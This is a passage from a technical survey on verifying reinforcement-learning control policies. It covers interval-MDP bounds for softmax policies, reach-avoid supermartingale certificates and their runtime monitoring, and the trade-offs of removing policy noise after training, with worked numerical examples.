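With a limit of five minutes per agent, Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 cruise control agents safe for unlimited time. They also succeeded with all 11 agents trained to keep a ball bouncing, and in 7 of 12 checks on agents balancing a pole on a cart. They had trained the agents with PPO, so these proofs cover the versions that always take the most likely action.

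When the cruise control sensors could be off by up to 0.05, the number of safety proofs fell from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the agents remain safe under such errors. But the other 17 could be safe too, since a timeout or an inconclusive result doesn't show that an agent is unsafe.

The published start region for cruise control includes a state from which every policy would crash. The rear car can begin at 36 m/s, 30 metres behind the lead car. Slowing to the lead car's speed of 28 m/s takes 8 seconds at 1 m/s², and the gap shrinks by 32 metres in that time. The experiments presumably used slightly different values.

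### A robot checked one moment at a time

Current work on robots verifies policies with more inputs, but sometimes over a much shorter horizon. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked deterministic policies that steer a robot around obstacles. Their own policy has 26 inputs, mostly distances measured by laser, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

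He and colleagues assume that each input may be off by up to 0.01 and use the tool POLAR to bound the resulting actions. POLAR describes the network's output as a polynomial in the sensor errors, plus an interval that covers the approximation error. The polynomial preserves links between quantities that plain intervals would lose. They then take nine actions from the computed range and simulate each for a single control interval. A state passes if none of the nine actions causes a collision.

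The check guarantees only the bounds on the actions, and He and colleagues state that it does not prove whole runs safe. In their experiments, agents trained with the standard algorithm TD3 passed the check in 98.4% of states but still collided in 15% of episodes. When the researchers moved their own policy from simulation to a real robot, the share of states that passed stayed at about 99%, while collisions rose from 1.7% to 8% of runs.

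The check averaged 2.5 seconds per state, even though the researchers limited the networks' hidden layers to 26 nodes so that POLAR could handle them.

### Bounding the softmax over a region

The three-step method does not work when the agent samples its actions, because a softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state. These probabilities also vary from state to state, so the verifier needs a range for each one that holds throughout the region.

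The range follows from the softmax formula. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z_j) gives

p_j = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠j} exp(z_i − z_j))

So the probability of action j rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Suppose the score of each action i stays between l_i and u_i in the region. Then p_j is highest when action j has its highest score and all the others have their lowest:

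p_j ≤ exp(u_j) / (exp(u_j) + Σ_{i≠j} exp(l_i))

The lower bound pairs action j's lowest score with the others' highest:

p_j ≥ exp(l_j) / (exp(l_j) + Σ_{i≠j} exp(u_i))

For example, if the score of action 1 is between 1 and 2 and the score of action 2 is between 0 and 0.5, the probability of action 1 is at most e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88, and at least e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5), or about 0.62.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses bounds of this kind, but its printed formula for the upper bound appears to contain a mistake. It replaces the other actions' scores with 1 − l_i instead of l_i. In the example, that gives e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73, which is lower than some probabilities the policy can reach. Bacci's thesis repeats the formula. The published results stand if the mistake is only in the text, but they may not be valid upper bounds if the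 program contains it too. The code is public, so this could be checked.

In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the correct version and point out that bounding the differences between scores can give tighter bounds. Suppose the two scores in the example are 1 + x and 0.5x, with x between 0 and 1. They have the same ranges as before, but they rise together, so their difference stays between 1 and 1.5. The probability of action 1 is then between 0.73 and 0.82, instead of between 0.62 and 0.88.

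### One successor or two

In the example, action 1 always scores higher than action 2, because its score is at least 1 and action 2's is at most 0.5. The deterministic version of the policy therefore always takes action 1, and its analysis follows one successor region. If the agent samples its actions instead, it takes action 2 with a probability between 0.12 and 0.38, so the analysis must follow two successor regions.

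If this happens at every step, the deterministic analysis has one region to track after 7 steps and the stochastic one has up to 128. With three actions, 6 steps already give 729. (These counts ignore the extra splitting described below.)

Sampling also prevents the use of an invariant to prove safety for unlimited time. An invariant for a softmax policy must contain the result of every action from each of its states, so it would also prove every other policy safe. No such invariant exists for cruise control, because the policy can keep choosing to accelerate until the cars collide. Bacci calls finding an invariant for a stochastic policy "highly unlikely", and the method for these policies covers a fixed number of steps. The certificates in the next section are another way to get guarantees without a time limit.

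### Building and solving an interval MDP

In 2020, Bacci and Parker handled a simpler kind of randomness, in which the agent was deterministic but a faulty actuator executed each action twice with probability 0.2. Because this probability is the same in every state, they could treat each region as a state of an ordinary MDP. They analysed 7 steps of a pendulum task this way, with up to about 225,000 regions.

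A softmax policy can give an action different probabilities in different states, so the 2022 method uses an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The method divides each region into pieces within which the action probabilities vary little. For each piece R_j and action a, it computes a range for the action's probability and a new region R_{j,a} that contains every state the action could lead to from R_j.

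The model leaves two things open: which piece contains the actual state, and which probabilities within the ranges apply. The solver chooses both to make failure as likely as possible. Let V_k(R) be the resulting probability of failure within k steps from region R. It is 1 if R contains any failure state, and 0 if R contains none and no steps remain. Otherwise

V_k(R) = max_j max_p Σ_a p_a V_{k−1}(R_{j,a})

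where p ranges over all the permitted probabilities that add up to 1.

The inner maximum is easy to compute. Each action starts at its lowest permitted probability, and the remainder goes to the actions with the most dangerous successors, up to their limits. Suppose that in the example, action 1 leads to a region with a failure probability of at most 0.01 and action 2 to one with at most 0.30. In the worst case, action 2 has its maximum probability of 0.38, and the bound is 0.62 × 0.01 + 0.38 × 0.30, or about 0.12.

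### Why the result is an upper bound

The central theorem states that for every state s in a region R, the true probability F_k(s) of failing within k steps is at most V_k(R).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If s is a failure state, then R contains a failure state and V_k(R) is 1. If s is safe and no steps remain, F_0(s) is 0, and V_0(R) cannot be lower. Now suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps. The state s lies in one of the pieces, and the policy's true action probabilities in s lie within the computed ranges, so the solver can choose that piece and those probabilities. Each action a takes s to a state inside R_{j,a}, where the failure probability is at most V_{k−1}(R_{j,a}) by assumption. With these choices, the solver's sum is at least F_k(s), so its maximum over all choices is too.

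The printed proof instead gives every transition its upper bound at once. In the example, these bounds add up to 0.88 + 0.38 = 1.26, so they are not a valid set of probabilities. The theorem still holds because the true probabilities are a permitted choice and are enough for the argument.

The method can prove that a failure probability is below 5%, but not that it is above 5%. Bacci and Parker point out that choosing the lowest permitted probabilities does not give a lower bound on failure, because the solver still picks the most dangerous pieces, including some that real runs may never reach.

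### Splitting regions where the policy varies

Bacci and Parker find the range of each action's score on each piece by solving two mixed-integer linear programs, one for the highest score and one for the lowest. In both programs, a binary variable for each ReLU indicates whether it is active.

With two actions, bounding each score separately takes four programs per piece. Bounding the difference between the two scores would take only two and would give the exact range of probabilities. With three actions, both methods take six programs, and bounding the differences would give bounds at least as tight. The tighter approach that Wei and colleagues mention would therefore have required no more programs in any of these tasks.

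A large piece may contain states in which the agent almost always brakes and others in which it almost always accelerates. The range of action probabilities is then close to 0 to 1 and gives very little information. Bacci and Parker therefore set a limit, φ, on the width of the range and split any piece whose range exceeds it.

The integer programs are slow, so the method first runs the network on 1,000 random states from the piece. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than φ, it splits the piece. Otherwise it runs the integer programs and accepts the piece only if the range they compute is narrow enough, so an unlucky sample can waste time but cannot make the result unsound.

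The method uses the same sample to choose where to cut. For each direction in the template, it sorts the sampled states along that direction and tries every possible cutting point. It chooses the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely, as measured by cross-entropy, a standard score for how well a classification fits. A minimum thickness prevents cuts that would produce uselessly thin pieces.

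Errors can grow along a path, so a small φ does not guarantee a tight final bound. The only way to learn how tight it will be is to compute it. Bacci's thesis incorrectly states that if each range is narrower than φ, the range for a path of k steps is narrower than φ^k. For example, two steps with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 each have a range of width 0.3, but their product lies between 0.36 and 0.81, a width of 0.45 rather than 0.3² = 0.09.

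### Cruise control results

Bacci and Parker trained the policies with PPO and verified the sampling versions. For cruise control, they bounded the probability of a crash within 7 steps under twelve settings, varying φ, the shape of the regions, and whether to merge regions. Merging replaces a new region with an earlier one that wholly contains it, which saves time but adds states that the run cannot be in.

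| Shape | φ = 0.5, merged | φ = 0.5, not merged | φ = 0.33, merged | φ = 0.33, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.17 (64 min) | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.040 (176 min) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.12 (52 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.031 (152 min) |
| Custom template | 0.53 (34 min) | 0.16 (48 min) | 0.47 (70 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |

All twelve results appear to concern the same trained network. If so, the true probability is at most 0.031, and the other bounds are higher only because the analysis was coarser. At the coarsest setting, using octagons instead of rectangles lowered the bound from 0.62 to 0.12 and took one extra minute.

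The custom template, which had been essential for the deterministic agents, was disappointing here. Bacci and Parker chose its directions to follow the boundaries between the network's decisions. In one part of the state space, it needed only 25 pieces, compared with 450 rectangles or 334 octagons. But with merging it gave much worse bounds than octagons, and they suspect this is because its larger pieces eventually overlap with the crash states.

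The best bound of 0.031 is weak evidence of a good policy, because it does not clearly separate the trained network from an agent that chooses each action by tossing a coin. The cars start 3 to 10 metres apart, and the rear car drives at 26 to 32 metres per second. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 study, 7 steps take 0.7 seconds. In the worst start state, the gap is 3 metres and closes at 4 metres per second. Even if the rear car accelerates throughout, the gap closes by only about 3 metres in that time. A crash within 7 steps therefore requires the agent to accelerate at nearly every step, which a coin-tossing agent would do in no more than a few percent of runs.

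Two steps later, no policy can avoid a crash from the worst start state, because the gap closes by about 3.2 metres in 0.9 seconds even under full braking. A correct worst-case bound on the crash probability for 9 steps would therefore have to be 1.

A separate bound for each part of the start region would be more informative, because it would distinguish starts where failure is unavoidable from those where the policy makes a difference. Bacci and Parker mapped such bounds for the pendulum in 2020 and found a failure probability of zero for some starting angles and speeds and higher bounds for others.

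### The bouncing ball and the pendulum

In the bouncing ball task, the agent can hit the ball downwards with a paddle, and it fails if the ball stops bouncing. For starting heights of 5 to 9 metres and speeds of up to 1 metre per second in either direction, rectangles with merging gave a bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure over 20 steps. This took 30 minutes. Octagons gave a bound of 0.0 in 33 minutes, and rectangles without merging gave 0.006 in 91 minutes.

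The 0.0 result is correctly proved, but it does not depend on training. As with the three small games, a sampled softmax policy can score zero only if every other policy would too. At 0.1 seconds per step, the 20 steps last 2 seconds, and a ball dropped from 5 metres takes about one second just to reach the ground. The 2021 proofs for the deterministic agents are far more informative because they cover unlimited time, in which a poor policy could let the ball come to rest.

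The pendulum was the hardest of the three tasks. The agent can push left, push right or do nothing, and the equations of motion are strongly non-linear. When the pendulum starts close to upright, its probability of leaving the recoverable range within 6 steps under the policy is at most 0.057. Computing this bound took about 70 minutes with rectangles and φ = 0.5, and merging did not change it. Attempts with 7 steps, or with octagons, reached the three-hour limit that Bacci and Parker had set for each run.

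The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 nodes for the ball and 64 for the other tasks. Most of the time went into building the interval MDP rather than solving it. For the deterministic cruise control agents, whose networks were the same size, a proof covering unlimited time took less than three minutes on average. The two studies used different start regions and templates, so the times are not directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with the extra branching that sampling causes.

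### Newer methods

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) replaces the interval MDP in this approach with richer models of uncertainty. For a system exposed to random disturbances, one of these models always gives tighter bounds than an earlier interval MDP built from the same division into regions. Tighter bounds could allow fewer, larger regions.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a method designed for speed, which combines polynomials like those in POLAR with bound propagation in the style of α,β-CROWN and processes many regions in parallel. The method can also be used in training to adjust a network so that its reachable regions stay small. For a policy that samples its actions, such a tool could propagate the regions forward, but the analysis would still have to branch over actions.

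In July 2026, Marzari and colleagues still described scalability as the main bottleneck for verification over many steps. They also said that worst-case methods tend either to miss rare failures over long horizons or to overestimate them heavily. Multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how far newer tools have moved beyond the 6 to 20 steps that Bacci and Parker reached, depending on the task.

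## Certificates for controllers in noisy systems

The interval bounds for cruise control, the bouncing ball and the pendulum cover at most 20 steps, because the analysis has to carry regions forward one step at a time. A certificate removes this limit. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, and checking conditions on single steps is enough to guarantee a property of runs of any length.

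Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for systems that must reach a target without first entering an unsafe region. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.) It is a function V that meets four conditions:

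1. V(x) is never negative.
2. V(x) is at most 1 in every start state.
3. V(x) is at least B in every unsafe state, where B is a number above 1.
4. In every state outside the target where V(x) is below B, the expected value of V after one more step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

V can still rise on a particular step. It only has to fall on average.

### Why the failure probability is at most 1/B

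We stop a run when it first reaches the target or a state where V is at least B, and define M_t as the value of V at step t, or at the stopping step if the run stopped earlier. M_0 is at most 1, and by condition 4 the expected value of M_t never increases, so that expected value stays at most 1.

Let q_t be the probability that the run has stopped at a value of B or more by step t. These runs contribute at least q_t · B to the average, and no run contributes a negative amount, so q_t · B ≤ 1 and therefore q_t ≤ 1/B for every t. A run cannot enter the unsafe region without V reaching B, so the probability of reaching that region before the target is at most 1/B, however long the run lasts.

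The constant ε guarantees that runs reach the target. Each step before stopping lowers the certificate's average value by at least ε, and that average cannot fall below zero, so a run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average. It therefore stops with probability 1 and stops in the target with probability at least 1 − 1/B. Proving a 99% probability of reaching the target requires B = 100.

The guarantee holds only until the run enters the target. If the system keeps running, noise can push it back out of the target, and a small risk that keeps recurring eventually causes a failure, as in Crazy Climber. For systems that run indefinitely, Žikelić and colleagues remove the target from the conditions. V must then not rise on average in any state where V is below B, which is much harder to achieve.

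### An example with one variable

Suppose a controller tries to keep a quantity x near zero. Each step adds the controller's action a and some noise w, so x′ = x + a + w. The policy is a = −0.5x, and the noise has mean 0 and variance 0.1. Together they give

x′ = 0.5x + w

The system starts with |x| at most 1, the target is |x| at most 0.5, and the unsafe region is |x| at least 10. Try V = x². The noise averages to zero, so the expected next value is

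E[V(x′)] = 0.25x² + 0.1

V therefore falls by 0.75x² − 0.1 on average. This decrease is 0.0875 at the edge of the target and larger farther out, so condition 4 holds with ε = 0.0875. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe region, so the failure probability is at most 1%. A run takes at most about 11 steps on average.

This bound uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so it also covers noise that is usually zero but occasionally very large. If the noise is known to be normally distributed, we can use V = exp(2x² − 2) instead. This function also falls on average everywhere outside the target, and it reaches about 10^86 at |x| = 10, so the same controller has a failure probability of at most about 10^−86.

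### When the policy adds its own noise

If the policy now samples its action from a normal distribution with mean −0.5x and variance 0.1, the certificate fails. The two sources of noise are independent, so their variances add up to 0.2, and V = x² falls by 0.75x² − 0.2 on average. At |x| = 0.5 this is −0.0125, so V rises on average just outside the target.

The decrease is positive only where |x| is above about 0.516, so with this V the target has to widen to about 0.52 or more. The failure bound remains 1%, but for a target of 0.52, ε shrinks from 0.0875 to 0.0028, and the bound on the average run length grows from 11 steps to 357. We could instead keep the original target and require the policy's variance to stay below 0.0875.

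The sampled policy may be good even though V = x² fails. If the environment's noise is also normal, most runs still reach the original target within a few steps, and a different V could prove this.

Certificates suit sampled policies better than the invariants and interval bounds in the previous case, which have to follow every action, however unlikely. Condition 4 only needs an average. For a softmax policy with a fixed menu of actions, it becomes

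Σ_a π(a|x) E[V(next state after a)] ≤ V(x) − ε

so an action with a tiny probability has little effect unless V is very large where it leads.

However, the main tools for neural network policies do not use this advantage. Žikelić and colleagues define a policy as a function from a state to one action, so all randomness comes from a disturbance in the environment. They train the initial policies with PPO, but they certify a deterministic policy. A user could move the policy's noise into the disturbance, as in the example, where only the total variance matters.

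The tools also assume that a small change in the state causes only a small change in the action. A softmax policy that always takes its most likely action violates this assumption, because its action jumps wherever two logits tie. The softmax probabilities change smoothly, so for a fixed set of actions, the policy that samples from them may be easier to certify than the deterministic version.

### How a network learns the certificate

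V = x² was easy to guess, but guessing rarely works when the policy is a neural network. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, trained a second network to serve as V. They used it to prove that a system settles into a stable region with probability 1. The version for reach-avoid tasks works as follows:

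1. PPO trains an initial policy.
2. A learner trains the network for V, with a penalty for every sampled state that violates one of the conditions.
3. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails, the verifier returns the offending states as counterexamples, the learner trains on them, and the next check uses a finer grid.

The loop ends with a valid certificate or a timeout. A timeout is inconclusive, since the policy may be unsafe or the learner may have failed to find a suitable V.

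Condition 4 is the hardest to check, because it involves the average of a neural network's output over all possible noise. Lechner and colleagues point out that averaging random samples would give only a statistical estimate. Their verifier instead divides the noise into small cells and uses bound propagation to find an upper limit on V in each cell. It then weights these limits by the cells' probabilities and adds them, which gives an upper limit on the true average.

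The verifier also has to cover infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of points and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to cover the states between them. In the one-variable example, for x between −10 and 10, V changes by at most 20 per unit of x and its expected next value by at most 10, so the average decrease changes by at most 30 per unit. If the average decrease is 0.0875 at a grid point, it stays positive within about 0.0029 of that point, so a uniform grid from −10 to 10 needs about 3,400 points. The same spacing needs about 12 million points in two dimensions and over 100 trillion in four.

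*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the grid with a solver that checks the conditions over every state, but such solvers scale poorly to large networks.

### From 90% to 99.9999%

Žikelić and colleagues tested three tasks, each with two state variables: steering a simple linear system towards zero, balancing a pendulum, and steering around two obstacles. They proved success probabilities of 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%, with a limit of three hours per run.

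These figures probably reflect the limits of the method more than the quality of the policies. In the linear task, a sensible controller should almost never fail, because the first coordinate starts within 0.05 of the target and more than 1.1 from the unsafe region, and the noise moves it by at most 0.01 per step.

High probabilities are difficult because they require a steep V. To prove 99.9999%, V has to climb from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe region, which makes the Lipschitz constant huge and the grid extremely fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, trained the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. The logarithm only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. (In the one-variable example, the logarithm of the exponential certificate is just 2x² − 2.)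 Condition 4 becomes

log E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − ε

so exp(V) is a certificate of the original kind. A small error in V now changes exp(V) by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount, which matters most where exp(V) is large. In an example that Badings and colleagues give for 99.99%, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

They also found a way to compute tighter Lipschitz constants. To measure the combined effect, they reimplemented the older method and ran both methods with a 30-minute limit. They counted a result if at least 8 of 10 repetitions finished.

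| Task | Older method: highest probability proved | Logarithmic method with tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% in 699 s | 99.9999% in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99.9999% in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80% in 721 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |
| Obstacles | 80% in 252 s | 99.9999% in 137 s |

Both changes contributed. On the harder linear layout, logarithms alone reached only 99%, and the tighter constants alone proved nothing.

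The number of state variables remains the main obstacle. With three, the method proved 99.9999% on one task in about 8 minutes but only 99.99% on another. With four, it reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in 5 of 10 repetitions. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, built the verifier's bounds into the training objective, so the certificate is valid as soon as the training loss reaches zero. This approach worked for up to five variables in continuous-time systems. Their sampling method handles at least ten, but it leaves a small region where the conditions may fail, and the bound on the failure probability is valid only if the conditions also hold there.

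### Certifying a policy without changing it

In these experiments the learner usually adjusts the policy along with V. This helps in building a safe controller, but the certified network is then no longer the one that reinforcement learning produced. Badings and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure effectively constructs a policy, although their paper's title includes the word "verification".

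Žikelić and colleagues also trained V alone on three frozen policies, each given only 20 rounds of PPO instead of 100, and failed on all three. When the learner could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but it still failed on the pendulum. The frozen policies were deliberately undertrained and may have been unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would succeed on a good frozen policy.

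Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a function over states that might serve as a certificate for the policy as it stands. This is the value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, proved that it can be converted when the reward has a suitable form. In the simplest case, the agent earns 1 per step once it has reached a goal that it never leaves. With discount factor γ, the value V is at most 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is

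W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x)

If γ = 0.9 and the goal is k steps away in a predictable environment, then W is 10 − 10 × 0.9^k, which is 1.9 at two steps, 1 at one step and 0 at the goal. W falls on every step, as required.

The theorem allows stochastic policies, but it applies only to properties that hold with probability 1, so it cannot prove that a policy fails less than 1% of the time. Abate and colleagues tested it on finite grid worlds, where they computed the value function by solving its equations. A trained value function is approximate, and W falls very slowly far from the goal. In the example, the decrease at 100 steps is about 0.00003, so a small training error could reverse it, and a verifier would still have to check the result.

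When a certificate gives a weak bound, there is a theoretical reason to keep looking for a better one. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of long-run properties, there are certificates with bounds arbitrarily close to the true probability. In one example, a gambler starts with 10 coins and repeatedly wins a coin with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49. The true probability of eventually going broke is about 0.67. One certificate proves that it is at least 0.62, and others come closer, though the theorem does not make these better certificates easy to find.

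### What if the model is wrong?

A certificate depends on the system's equations and the distribution of the noise, and real systems never match either one exactly. Very high probabilities are especially sensitive to these mismatches. In the one-variable example, the bound of 10^−86 assumes normal noise. Suppose the noise is instead zero except for a jump of 9.5 up or down about once in 900 steps. Its variance is still 0.1, so the 1% bound from V = x² still holds, but a run that starts at x = 1 now has a chance of about 1 in 1,800 of landing in the unsafe region on the first step.

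A certificate can allow for some error in the model. V = x² works with the original target for any noise variance below 0.1875 or, with the variance at 0.1, even if the factor 0.5 in the equation is actually as high as 0.77. Mallik and Žikelić (2026) automate this reasoning in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*. They treat the unknown numbers as extra state variables that never change, and search for a certificate valid for every value in a given range. Their algorithms handle systems described by polynomials and were tested on random walks rather than trained networks. The policies are deterministic. When the method also constructs the policy, its actions may depend on the true values of the unknown numbers, so someone would have to measure those values before using the policy.

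Sometimes the model is right at first and then the environment changes in one place. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes a warehouse robot with a certificate that, with probability at least 0.88, it will get from one room to the next without hitting a wall. If something then changes in a nearby room, perhaps because of spilled water or a new obstacle, *VeRecycle* treats that whole room as unsafe. If V is at least m everywhere in the room, the proof above shows that the robot enters it with probability at most 1/m before reaching its target. The new guarantee is therefore 1 − 1/m or the old guarantee, whichever is lower. For this robot, it is 0.70.

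This calculation takes about a thousandth of the computing time needed for a new certificate. It requires knowing where the change is, but not what it does, and everything outside the changed area must still match the model. If V is below 1 anywhere in that area, no guarantee remains.

### Watching the certificate during operation

When nobody knows whether or where the model is wrong, a program can test the certificate while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for doing this. The method observes a single run and raises an alarm when V falls too little on average. V may rise by chance even if the certificate is valid, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence rather than react to a single increase.

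It does this by placing imaginary bets against the certificate. In one of their examples, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 forwards or slips 0.01 backwards at each step. The model gives a slip probability of 1/4. V is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor scores a slip as 3/4 and a forward step as −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by

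1 + λ × score

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the step. With λ = 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875.

If the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. The wealth is never negative, so it meets the same conditions as V in the proof above. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If the alarm is set to go off at a wealth of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot runs.

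Now suppose the robot reaches a slope where it slips half the time. With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows by about 10% per step, and a monitor that starts there typically raises the alarm after roughly 30 steps. But the robot needs about 600 steps to reach the slope, and by then the wealth of a monitor that has been betting since the start has typically shrunk to a few millionths. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the monitor open new betting accounts along the way and add up their wealth. Their experiments show that giving more weight to recent observations and to those from nearby states also helps.

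The monitor tests only the states the run visits, so a run without an alarm does not show that the certificate is valid elsewhere. An alarm can also come too late if the first sign of trouble is a single large jump into the unsafe region.

Because the monitor observes only states, it cannot distinguish extra noise in the environment from extra noise in the policy. If a team certifies a deterministic policy but deploys a version that samples its actions, the extra noise counts as evidence against the certificate. But in the one-variable example, the monitor would probably not detect it, because the average decrease is too small only where |x| is between 0.5 and about 0.62, and a run passes through that range in a few steps at most.

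## Removing or adding randomness after training

In Crazy Climber, always taking the most likely action removed every failure, but the same change can ruin a policy that worked well. Adding noise to a trained policy makes it possible to prove how the policy performs when someone tampers with its observations.

### The case for switching off the noise

Algorithms such as PPO need randomness during training to discover which actions work, but the trained policy no longer needs it for that purpose. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, describe training a stochastic policy and deploying its deterministic version as common practice. They argue that stochastic policies usually fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability that cars, industrial plants and robots require. A deterministic policy is easier to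 trace because an engineer who feeds it a recorded sensor log gets the same actions again. The paper assumes the safety advantage without testing it.

Its theory covers continuous actions to which the agent adds fresh noise at every step:

a = μ(s) + noise

Here μ is a deterministic policy. The noise averages zero, and if an action consists of d numbers, the average squared length of the noise is at most dσ². Let J_A be the expected return with the noise and J_D the expected return without it. Then

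|J_D − J_A| ≤ L √d σ

We can prove the bound by treating a noisy run as a run of a deterministic policy with each action shifted by a random amount. J_A is then the average of J_D over all possible shifts. By assumption, shifting the action at step t by a distance x changes the expected return by at most L_t · x. The average shift has length at most √d σ, so summing over the steps gives the bound, where L is the sum of the L_t.

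Training on the noisy return may also favour a different network from the one that would be best without noise. Montenegro and colleagues show that this reduces the return by at most 2L√d σ. They also construct a case in which the reduction is at least 0.28L√d σ, so no general bound of this form could be much tighter.

The bound depends mainly on the assumption that L is finite, which is least plausible where safety is at stake. If a tiny change in steering decides whether a car passes a post or hits it, and nothing else is random, then no finite L exists. L can also be very large. Under the paper's conditions on the environment, it grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, and this factor is 10,000 for γ = 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, any two policies' returns already differ by at most 200, so with the remaining constants near 1 and a single action dimension,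 the bound is uninformative once σ reaches 0.02.

Montenegro and colleagues tested the effect of removing noise after training on three simulated tasks (swimming, hopping and running), using noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between the returns with and without noise grew with the variance, as predicted. But the best deterministic policies came from training with variances of 1 or 10, because too little noise slows learning. The experiments measured return, not failures, and kept the noise level fixed, whereas many implementations adjust it during training.

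Softmax policies need a different bound because they do not add noise to an action. The cut-off bound from the three small games, 1 − (1 − δ)^k over k steps, also applies to them, where δ is the highest total probability that the policy gives, in any state, to actions other than its top one. In the example with the 1% slip, the difference between the two versions equals this bound.

### A budget that only a mixture can meet

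Suppose an agent makes one decision. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action B has a reward and cost of 0. The expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

If the agent picks A with probability q, its expected reward and expected cost are both q. The best permitted policy therefore has q = 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. Training will produce a q close to this, perhaps 0.499 or 0.501. Sampled policies with these two values behave almost identically. But the most-likely-action version always picks B at 0.499, getting no reward, and always picks A at 0.501, incurring twice the permitted cost.

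The budget limits only the average cost. Under the best policy, half of all runs still have a cost of 1, so capping the cost of every run requires a different constraint.

This is an example of a constrained MDP, which has a reward to maximize and one or more expected costs to keep within limits. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extended the earlier theory to such problems. Their algorithm gives each cost a price λ_i, which rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. The policy then minimizes one combined score, the negative of the return plus each cost's excess over its budget times its price. Switching off the noise changes this score by at most

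(1 + λ_1 + … + λ_K) L √d σ

for K constraints, because every cost can shift by as much as the return, and its price multiplies the shift.

The theory also assumes a saddle point among deterministic policies, meaning a policy and a set of Lagrange multipliers such that neither can be improved while the other is fixed. The example with A and B has no such point. Always choosing B stays below the budget, so the multiplier falls to zero, which makes A better. Always choosing A exceeds the budget, so the multiplier rises until B is better. With continuous actions, this problem may not arise. If A means full throttle and B means none, and reward and cost both rise in proportion to the throttle, a deterministic policy can choose half throttle.

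Even where a saddle point exists, the guarantee for the deployed policy contains a term proportional to σ/ω. This is because the algorithm uses a penalty of strength ω to keep the Lagrange multipliers from growing without limit, which caps them at a level proportional to 1/ω. Montenegro and colleagues suggest shrinking σ and ω together as the desired error shrinks, but this leaves the term the same size. For the term to vanish, σ would have to shrink faster than ω, or the multipliers would have to stay well below the cap.

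In the experiments on a grid world with walls, the deterministic versions of the policies had almost the same returns and costs as the sampled ones, though these policies used a softmax, which the theorem does not cover. On a control task with a cost on the actions, switching off per-step noise lowered the cost significantly, probably because the noise had been adding to it.

### A corridor where every place looks the same

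Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a small example in which no deterministic policy reaches the goal. A corridor has three squares and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the first square and can choose "left" or "right". Choosing "left" in the first square leaves it where it is. The controls are reversed in the second square and work normally in the third. All three squares look identical to the agent, and it remembers nothing, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of choosing "right".

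If p = 1, the agent moves from the first square to the second, back to the first, and so on forever. If p = 0, it never leaves the first square. For anything in between, let T_i be the expected number of steps to the goal from square i:

T_1 = 1 + p T_2 + (1 − p) T_1

T_2 = 1 + p T_1 + (1 − p) T_3

T_3 = 1 + (1 − p) T_2

Solving these gives

T_1 = 2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

The agent needs the fewest steps on average, 11.7, at p = 2 − √2 (about 0.59). It needs about 44 at p = 0.95 and about 82 at p = 0.05.

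A model checker would report that the best sampled policy reaches the goal with probability 1, while its most-likely-action version always chooses "right" and reaches the goal with probability 0.

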